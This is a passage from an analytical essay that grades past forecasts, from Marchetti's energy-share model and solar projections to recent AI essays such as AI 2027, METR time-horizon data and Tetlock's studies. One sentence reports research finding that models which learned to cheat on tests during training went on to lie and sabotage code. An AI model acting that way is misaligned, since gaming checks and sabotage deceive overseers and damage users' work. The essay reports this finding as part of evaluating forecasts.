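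Marchetti's forecasts of energy shares missed by 18 percentage points on average. A forecast that the shares would stay at their 1975 levels would have missed by about 6. His model also predicted that nuclear power's share would rise steadily, but it levelled off and is now about 4 percent. Coal still supplies more than a quarter of the world's energy.

From the mid-1980s, most of the energy shares that Marchetti had charted were nearly flat. Smil was among the first to say plainly that the model had failed. In 2000, in a passage that Devezas and his colleagues quote, he wrote that many forces had begun to reshape the system after 1973 and had left the shares "largely stable". He listed the revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and a surprisingly efficient China. In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Modis (2024) finds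 that coal and gas had started to depart from the model's lines as early as the mid-1960s. If so, the break began before Marchetti published, but it was still small enough to look like a normal fluctuation.

Marchetti blamed his model's errors on laws that prohibited burning natural gas in power stations. Lovins also cites the American law, in force from 1978 to 1987, as a reason his own picture of gas and coal was wrong. But Marchetti's defence conflicts with his earlier claim that the energy system absorbs political shocks and returns to its path. After the American ban ended, the fuels' market shares did not return to the path he had predicted.

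In *A Contribution to the Methodology of Long-Term Energy Scenarios*, Alba and Rech (2002) set out to update Marchetti's work but concluded that its predictions had rarely come true, especially for single countries. They noticed that it considers only each fuel's share of energy use, not the amount used. Coal's share of world energy fell for most of the twentieth century while the amount burned kept rising. A fuel with a falling share still has mines, railways and power stations that are worth using, and it can recover when a rival fuel becomes expensive, as happened with oil in the 1970s.

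Others have tried to rescue the logistic model by redefining its energy sources. Devezas and his colleagues merged oil and gas and treated improved efficiency as an energy source. For example, if the world gets 1.5 times as much output from each unit of energy, they count a 45 percent share for fossil fuels as 30 percent fossil fuels and 15 percent efficiency. With this change the curves continue smoothly. Modis merged oil with coal instead, left efficiency out, and also got smooth curves. Both gave sensible reasons for their groupings, but they chose them after seeing where the old lines had failed. That much freedom makes it easy to fit the past, so a good fit is weak evidence about the future.

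Modis published new forecasts that anyone can check. Using data up to 2020, he expected solar power to overtake wind after 2024, and in 2025 solar roughly matched wind. He also expected the combined share of coal and oil in world energy to fall from 57 percent in 2022 to 54 percent in 2025, which overestimated the decline. He forecast that solar will supply 26 percent of all energy in 2050.

The institute where Marchetti worked also produced a far more detailed study of the world's energy future, which took several years and cost millions of dollars. Craig and his colleagues recount how a visiting scholar, Will Keepin, reproduced its results almost exactly using a hand calculator and some of the study's input assumptions. The supply forecasts came straight from those assumptions, and the large model had added very little.

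### Too little solar, then too much

The failures of the 1970s visions made some people too pessimistic. In 2006, Smil told an audience of energy researchers that there was "no Moore's law for energy systems" and that new technologies would not follow "simplistic notions" of exponentially falling costs. He pointed out that the price of silicon for solar cells had more than doubled. The shortage behind that increase soon ended, and over the next fifteen years the price of solar panels fell by more than 90 percent. Smil was wrong about costs, but he was right that energy systems take decades to change, since solar power still supplies only a few percent of the world's primary energy.

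The International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, made the same mistake in its numbers for about two decades. In its main scenario in 2009, it projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from about 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had more than ten times as much by the end of 2025. The agency raised its projections in nearly every annual report, but for years it kept assuming that annual installations would stay roughly level.

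The agency had a defence much like Lovins's. Its main scenarios were conditional projections that assumed governments would keep to existing or announced policies, and governments instead introduced generous new subsidies. But the agency also underestimated how cheap the panels would become. Each doubling of total production has cut their price by at least a fifth, and lower prices attract more buyers, so the next doubling comes sooner. Capacity has doubled about seven times since 2009, and at a fifth per doubling, that alone would cut the price by nearly 80 percent.

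Tony Seba, an American entrepreneur and lecturer, promised in the subtitle of *Clean Disruption of Energy and Transportation* (2014) that oil, gas, coal, nuclear power, electric utilities and conventional cars would be obsolete by 2030. Solar capacity had grown by about 43 percent a year since 2000, to roughly 140 gigawatts in 2013. Seba reasoned that if this growth continued, the world could run entirely on solar energy by 2030.

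Growth at that pace would have given about 10,000 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Actual capacity was between 2,500 and 3,000 gigawatts, a growth rate of about 28 percent a year. Almost no other source of energy has grown so fast for so long, yet Seba's projection was already more than three times too high after twelve years. The agency's error on solar was larger than his by 2025, and in the opposite direction. However, Seba's conclusion that solar would replace everything else by 2030 depends on the pace never slowing, and it will almost certainly prove wrong.

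In *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (2017), James Arbib and Tony Seba predicted that fleets of self-driving electric taxis would provide 95 percent of the miles Americans travel by car within ten years of regulators approving such vehicles. They expected this to happen by 2030. They also predicted that world oil demand would peak by 2020 at about 100 million barrels a day and fall to 70 million by 2030. Demand did not peak by 2020, and was about 104 million barrels a day in 2025.

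Electric cars have spread quickly, though not in the way Seba described. About a quarter of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrid, but only about a tenth of those sold in the United States, and private buyers rather than taxi fleets bought most of them. Because approval comes city by city and state by state, Arbib and Seba could argue that the ten years have barely started. But their date for the oil peak has passed, and 2030 is now too close for their other predictions to come true by then. Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year and own nearly 300 million, so even if every new vehicle sold from now on were electric, most vehicles on the road in 2030 would still burn petrol or diesel.

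## How are the AI essays of the 2020s doing so far?

Seba's deadline is 2030, but three recent essays about AI make predictions for earlier dates, some of which have already passed. *What 2026 looks like* (2021), *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025) have mostly been right about where the technology was going, often wrong about when, and less reliable about governments and the public. The two later essays also put dates on the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1964. They predict that AI will take over AI research in about 2027 and far surpass people soon afterwards, which has not yet been settled.

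### A story written one year at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He described 2022, then worked out 2023 as if that description were true, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid the usual storytelling method of choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story, and he challenged anyone who held this against him to produce an equally detailed story written in 2021 that was more accurate.

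In 2025 a reader picked out 35 claims about the first three years and graded them.

| Year | Claims | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The grader printed totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

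The figures are rough because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. For example, the grader listed Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among his most impressive forecasts. But Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

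His best forecasts were about how people would use language models. He expected models to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, which researchers now call chain of thought. He also expected developers to combine several models into "bureaucracies", much like today's agent systems, in which one model calls on another or checks its work. For 2025, he wrote that making models bigger would no longer matter most and that developers would concentrate on "making them run longer" before they answered. He was too pessimistic about 2024, when he expected the notes would still tend to turn into gibberish. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September.

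Astral Codex Ten wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", with some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than in the story. AI also learned to play Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, three years early. The game matters because Kokotajlo thought companies would create AI agents by training language models on games, but they used maths, coding and web research instead. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" on the business side, because processing video is very expensive and few customers would pay more for a chatbot that plays Minecraft.

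He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but nearly all of them were late. His largest error was about propaganda. In the story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship become so strong that by 2026 the internet has split into four political territories, and conservative Christians have their own email client and payment processor. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he thought AI propaganda might be having a large effect that nobody can see. That could be true of propaganda, but a split in the internet would be easy to see.

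Some of his forecasts were too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, but more than a billion now use AI. He predicted that in 2025, AI systems asked for research ideas would mostly produce "plausible-sounding-garbage". In 2026, AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics.

People grade this story partly because it did so well. It can't tell us how accurate such stories are on average.

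### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted the future of AI, the power grid and world politics from the growth of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has grown tenfold.

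Aschenbrenner counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that computing power and algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly 3.2. The two factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add:

orders of magnitude gained = (0.5 + 0.5) × years

At one order of magnitude a year, effective compute would grow by 4.8 orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027, to about 63,000 times its starting level. Aschenbrenner thought this would bring another jump as large as the one to GPT-4 from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or changes that let a model make better use of its existing abilities, such as giving it tools or more time to think.

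Unhobbling is much harder to measure than computing power. To express it in orders of magnitude, one has to estimate how much extra computing power would have produced the same improvement, and that amount varies by task.

An audit of public data in June 2025 found Aschenbrenner's predicted pace roughly right. The computing power used to train xAI's Grok 3 was about two and a half times the trend, while several other leading models were at a third to two-thirds of it. The audit estimated plausible gains of 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year from algorithms and 0.2 to 0.9 from unhobbling. Together, these give 0.4 to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or growth of 2.5 to 50 times a year. Aschenbrenner's figures fall within that range, but it is wide enough to include almost any forecast of rapid progress.

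His forecasts for hardware are easier to check. He expected the largest training cluster to use about one gigawatt of power in 2026. In mid-2025 the biggest known clusters had only a third to a half of the chips his trend implied. But by September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of the evidence up to May 2026, credits him with several other good calls. He argued that models would improve greatly if they could think for longer, shortly before o1 did so. He also expected electricity, not chips, to limit American data centres, and companies to turn to natural gas despite their climate pledges. Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a single site. But according to the review, anyone who followed the chip industry closely could have worked out most of this.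 Aschenbrenner's contribution was to combine it into one story with dates.

Two other scorecards from 2026 relied heavily on AI. For one published in March, Anthropic's model Claude did the grading, Google's Gemini acted as a critic, and a human wrote the prompts. Claude also did much of the research and drafting for a scorecard from the middle of the year, though its human author takes responsibility for the grades. AI grading has a weak record, at least with older models. The person who graded Kokotajlo's story also tried OpenAI's o3-mini, and its marks differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The scorecards also aren't fully independent, since the mid-2026 one reuses the 2025 audit's verdict on computing power.

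All of these reviews came out before some important evidence, so three of their verdicts need another look.

| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Verdict in mid-2026 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year at a leading company by mid-2026 | Behind | Missed, perhaps by about six months |
| Open models fade away | Wrong | Wrong, though the best models are closed |
| A US government AI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | Open, with little sign of it |

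Anthropic's securities filing reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. That was 47 percent more than in the second quarter, and one more quarter of such growth would bring the yearly rate to $100 billion. Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast would then be off by six months, which is a small error when revenue is growing this fast. The March scorecard had called revenue his clearest miss.

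Open models, which anyone can download and run, are still only a few months behind the best publicly available ones. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. A narrower version of Aschenbrenner's claim has held up, because the strongest models remain proprietary and Alibaba has kept its new flagship closed too. But he wanted to lock down the labs to keep the technology from rivals, and a lead of a few months only delays them.

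Aschenbrenner expected the government to bring the leading AI companies into something like the Manhattan Project, with trillions of dollars from Congress. Anthropic has instead sold shares to the public, and the main proposals in Congress would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, not a state laboratory. He also expected tighter export controls. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that Washington had loosened them, but in November 2026 a new rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. He may still turn out to be right about the direction of export controls.

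### AI 2027 and its moving grade

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* using a method much like Kokotajlo's earlier one, along with trend extrapolations and wargames. They wrote the story period by period until it reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. In the final version, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that speeds up its own research. The AI outdoes the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year, while China struggles to keep up.

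AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the team's own predictions for 2025. Most of the grades measure pace. A score of 1 means something is changing as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65. The table shows some of the graded predictions and two later ones that we can now check.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
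| Score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, during 2026 | $55 billion | $68 billion by the third quarter |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | Less than 27 hours |

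A pace score is more lenient than a hit rate, because an event that comes late still gets partial credit. Anyone who uses one also assumes that events are following the story and will eventually reach its end. Kurzweil made a similar assumption when he counted late predictions as "essentially correct".

The overall score also depends on how the predictions' scores are combined. The fifteen predictions have a mean score of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them concern computing power. The team thought computing power was a weaker indicator of progress than other measures, so it averaged by category instead. That gave the lower figure, so the self-graders did not simply choose the most flattering method.

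At 0.65 of the predicted pace, the events the story sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The start of 2027 was 1.75 years after publication, and 1.75 / 0.65 is about 2.7 years.

One of the grades depends on which of two curves is used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that it can complete with a given success rate. The AI Futures Project shared a graph of the time horizons it expected, but drew the curve incorrectly. Real progress by early 2026 was 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the team's 2025 forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve. The forecasting model's curve is a better guide to what the team believed, but readers saw the published curve, which misled them about the pace of progress.

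Critics also objected to the model itself, because it allowed each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at a minute or an hour. Small changes in how quickly the doublings shorten therefore move the date a lot. By August 2026 the team had called this one of the method's huge weaknesses and was giving more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

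The worst grade in February was for that kind of speed-up. A writer at Second Thoughts pointed out that "uplift", the amount by which AI accelerates AI research, scored only 17 percent, although it is the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point than they had thought. Suppose a doctor predicts that a child who measures 120 centimetres will reach 126 in a year. A year later the child measures 121, and the doctor learns that the first measurement should have been 115. The child grew six centimetres, as predicted, but measured from 120 it appears to have grown only one, or 17 percent of the predicted growth. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that the team overestimated how useful AI already was in 2025.

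In August 2026 the team raised the overall score to between 0.7 and 0.9, partly because revenue and other measures had improved. But the team had also dropped the older predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, where the story had done badly. The two scores therefore cover different predictions, and some of the increase may come from the new list.

Its largest numerical error in August was about public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey used to track it. In the story, China's government also merges the country's AI companies and puts enormous effort into getting chips by mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened. China has since proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and promised faster AI legislation. The government is clearly paying attention to AI, but as a regulator, and it has not created a national AI company.

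An independent tracker of 53 predictions rates 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, only 4 as behind, and 22 as too early or too unclear to call. Predictions about security have tended to come true early. In the story, AI becomes an excellent hacker in early 2027, but Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

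### Technology and politics

All three essays seem to have done better on technology than on politics. The person who graded Kokotajlo's 2021 story had the same impression. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* suggests this is because computing power and electricity use follow fairly regular trends, while elections and alliances don't.

Comparing the political forecasts with the technical ones is not entirely fair. Many of the political forecasts have later deadlines, so they have had less chance to come true. The technical ones were often easier, since extending a line on a graph would have produced much the same answer. That would be the natural benchmark, but hardly any of the graders compared the essays with it.

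There are exceptions in both directions. Kokotajlo foresaw one political event, the chip dispute between the United States and China, though he put it too late. Some technical forecasts failed. Aschenbrenner wrote that deep learning "generalises surprisingly benignly", meaning that AI trained to behave well in ordinary situations will usually behave well in new ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls this probably his worst-aged claim, because researchers later found that models that learned to cheat on tests during training could go on to lie and sabotage code.

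A forecast's accuracy seems to depend more on whether it continued a trend that people were already measuring than on whether it was technical. Spending on data centres had such a trend in 2024, but the honesty of AI systems and the politics of nationalisation did not. The same distinction explains much of Kahn and Wiener's success in forecasting computers.

### What people without a story expected

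Forecasters who didn't write stories mostly expected AI to progress more slowly. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions about world events, gave it a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The squared errors of these forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

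These forecasts were bad, but they don't show that Kokotajlo would have done better, since his 2021 story doesn't mention the contest. A single question is also a very small sample.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to eighteen. *AI 2027* has a similar record. It got the direction right, but its dates are often somewhat early. It may have done well so far more because its authors expected fast progress than because they wrote a story.

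*AI 2027* and ordinary forecasts made the same mistake on some questions. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, while *AI 2027* came close.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier estimates of training costs Kokotajlo had used in 2021, predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours at a 50 percent success rate by the end of the year. She gave an 80 percent chance that it would be below roughly 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. In November, METR's figure for the best public model was 27 hours. METR had since switched to harder tasks,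 so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but her original forecast now looks very good. She had made it by extending a trend and adjusting it slightly for recent acceleration.

### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements, which show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models match or beat the skilled people METR tested on most coding and optimisation tasks.

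The models are much weaker where success is hard to check. METR also asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

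These results suggest that progress is behind the forecast in *AI 2027*. Its model implied a horizon of three working weeks, or about 120 hours, at an 80 percent success rate by the end of 2026. METR's 27 hours is for a 50 percent success rate, so the horizon at 80 percent must be shorter. Even growing from 27 to 120 hours would take more than two doublings, or nearly eight months at the current speed. The real gap may be smaller, because the new tasks are harder and the companies have stronger unreleased models.

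The measurements are uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed them, allowing for more error in the figures for how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is far larger in ordinary work. Using data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, he found that *AI 2027* overstates the length of task AI can complete by a factor of more than 110, which is nearly seven doublings, or about two years at METR's pace. Part of the difference arises because his data covers research, while the *AI 2027* curve covered only coding. The criticism is still relevant because its scenario needs AI to do research.

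Other evidence suggests that the story is early. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research inside the company. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI. Taking 80 percent of a doubling gives

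2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times is five months ahead of their own *AI 2027*, one of the boldest AI scenarios. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November, so if METR is right, AI has advanced faster than they expected. They now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

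That is a big change to base mainly on one report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The team's forecasts have also changed a lot within a year. In February, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029, and by November he expected the harder step of automated research in 2027.

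Even if AI takes over research next year, an intelligence explosion may not follow. Davidson (2026) treats these as separate claims in *Updates from METR report*. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI must supply more research labour, that labour must produce more research, and the research must improve AI enough to start the next round. Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first step and weaker evidence for the other two. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage could hold them back later even though it has not done so yet.

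The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will automate the whole process. He points to programming, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need programmers and the benefits to users remain unclear. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify, such as deciding what to do next, which would limit the speed of the whole process. METR's results on judgment partly support him, though models are improving at such work too.

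Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, but he gave no probability, so a grader will have to guess how confident he was. Lifland and his colleagues' forecast is easier to score because they gave individual probabilities, ranging from 35 to 65 percent, that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

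## What do comparisons across many futurists show?

Published hit rates for futurists range from 3 to 76 percent, and much of that gap comes from how graders choose and score the claims. The larger studies still suggest that forecasts for the next few years do better than forecasts for the distant future, and that forecasts about computing do better than those about most other technologies. They also suggest that people who explain everything with one big idea do worse on political questions than people who use many.

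### The futurists on Wikipedia's list

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu wanted a sample of futurists that he hadn't chosen himself, so he used Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. He left out six, including Stephen Hawking, mostly because they had made hardly any predictions he could check. He graded the other eight strictly, counting near misses as misses and ignoring claims that something "may" happen.

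Only three of the eight made enough clear predictions for a meaningful score. Most of what Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt wrote was too vague to grade. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, who expected many space colonies by about 2010, got none of his checkable predictions right. The table adds two people who weren't on the list.

| Predictor | Share right | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | The first part of *Visions* (1997) |
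| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Wikipedia's list of his predictions |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | 10% | *Futurewise* (1998) |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | About 50% | Nine predictions from 2004 |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | 23 bets, by his own count |

Luu thought the futurists failed because they applied a few big ideas, or "big hammers", to every subject and knew little about most of those subjects. This approach led to bad predictions even when the idea was true. Dixon correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread very fast, but didn't ask why anyone would then want the extra lines. Kaku predicted that microprocessors would be obsolete by 2020 and fibre optics would not, because he thought devices that use quantum effects would dominate.

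The better predictors knew their subjects in detail and criticised their own mistakes. Yegge had worked in large software companies. In internal memos from the 1990s that came out in a court case, Microsoft's leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. Luu couldn't score the memos because they gave no dates. Caplan's perfect record comes from betting against other people's wild claims, a method that can't predict a big change until it is nearly certain.

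This comparison is weaker than it looks. After finding that everyone on the list had done badly, Luu picked the better predictors from memory, and he admits that this could bias the result. People tend to remember forecasters who were right. Luu replies that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. But Yegge was writing about one industry, mostly five to ten years ahead, and with only nine predictions his true accuracy could be from about 20 to 80 percent. Kaku also fits the explanation poorly, since he had interviewed more than 150 scientists and evidently didn't gain their judgment.

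### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics often answered that nobody can predict so far ahead. To test that objection, he asked the small firm Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction and were famous for their stories, not for being right. Arb used only their nonfiction and collected about a third of it. Nearly all the predictions were about events at least thirty years ahead.

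| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the unclear ones | Share right, counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* rounds up the figures for all three writers, to about half for Asimov, a similar rate for Clarke and "closer to 35%" for Heinlein. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech 2022), similarly concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

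Some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Heinlein's correct predictions are less impressive. He got credit for saying that there would be no time travel and that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, although elsewhere he had predicted that medicine would conquer it.

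### Why Luu and Karnofsky disagree

Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up, and objects in particular to his leaving out near misses. Leaving them out raises the scores by 3 to 9 percentage points, as the table shows. That is too little to explain why the science fiction writers scored several times higher than the futurists on Wikipedia's list, and Luu accepts that the writers did better.

The choice of claims probably matters more. One passage that Arb marked "unambiguously right" consists of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Another such passage predicted that pollution's effects would become more apparent, which was already happening. Luu would have refused to grade the first and would have considered the second too easy to count. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

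Karnofsky's answer is that many of the predictions were hard. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. But if these ratings measured difficulty well, the hard predictions should have failed much more often, and they failed only slightly more often. Leaving out the unclear ones, 40 percent of those rated 4 or 5 came true (25 of 62), compared with 44 percent of all predictions. Heinlein accounts for the whole drop, with only 1 of his 17 hard predictions right, while Asimov and Clarke did better on their hard predictions than overall. Perhaps those two predicted best when they departed from conventional wisdom, but it seems at least as likely that graders who knew the outcomes couldn't tell what had seemed obvious in 1960. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were hard, purely about technology and gave a clear date.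 Of these, 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 unclear.

A later check gives a rough idea of how much the grades depend on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used language models to extract and grade the predictions in one Asimov article. The models found ten of Arb's fourteen predictions and gave seven of the ten the same grade. They generally graded lower than Arb, and Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring their grades closer to Arb's, so the real disagreement is probably larger.

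Neither Karnofsky nor Luu has a benchmark forecast to compare the futurists' predictions with. Karnofsky says there is no clear numerical standard and that he judged the predictions by how hard they seemed to him. Luu compares the futurists with Yegge and Microsoft's executives, who were predicting different things over different periods. Nobody knows how many of Asimov's predictions an engineer or a well-read journalist would have got right in 1964.

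Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions about the record. Karnofsky wants to know whether a long-range forecast can deserve serious attention, and for him it is enough that bold claims come true fairly often, even if the forecasters were much too sure of them. Luu wants to know whether futurists are reliable, and by either set of figures they are not.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by writing the questions himself and asking for probabilities. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over nearly two decades they gave him about 82,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

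Tetlock also gave the experts a questionnaire about how they thought, and placed them on a scale between two types from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs try to explain as much as possible with the one big thing they know, while foxes combine many smaller things and more readily admit exceptions. Foxes gave better-calibrated probabilities and were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst on longer-range questions in their own field. They seem to have used their knowledge to build stronger cases for what they already believed, and then gave more extreme probabilities.

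More famous experts tended to make worse forecasts. Those whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, probably because a confident story with one cause makes better television. Even foxes, who forecast better than other experts, did worse than formal statistical models.

Most of Tetlock's questions looked one to five years ahead. In his later book *Superforecasting*, he wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined toward chance by five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the original study had no data on whether longer forecasts are useless, although some readers took the decline as proof that they are.

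They did have a small side study. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders, including secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022. The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods. The last column shows the score from assigning every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change happened.

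| | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same probability for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Specialists and non-specialists both beat a constant forecast based on how often the changes actually occurred, which the forecasters could not have known in advance. So they had some foresight, even over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. As the horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons.

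The study is too small to settle much. It had 15 nuclear specialists and 9 border specialists, who answered in a hurry. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on those three countries. Tetlock had also chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance.

### Larger samples of technology forecasts

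In 2012 a research team working for the US Defense Department tried to measure the accuracy of technology forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess.

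In the same line of work, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts. Experts' forecasts had the highest share of events that happened at all, but their timing was often off, and trends were better at predicting when something would happen. Delays were no more common than early arrivals, so these forecasters, unlike Kurzweil, weren't generally too optimistic about speed.

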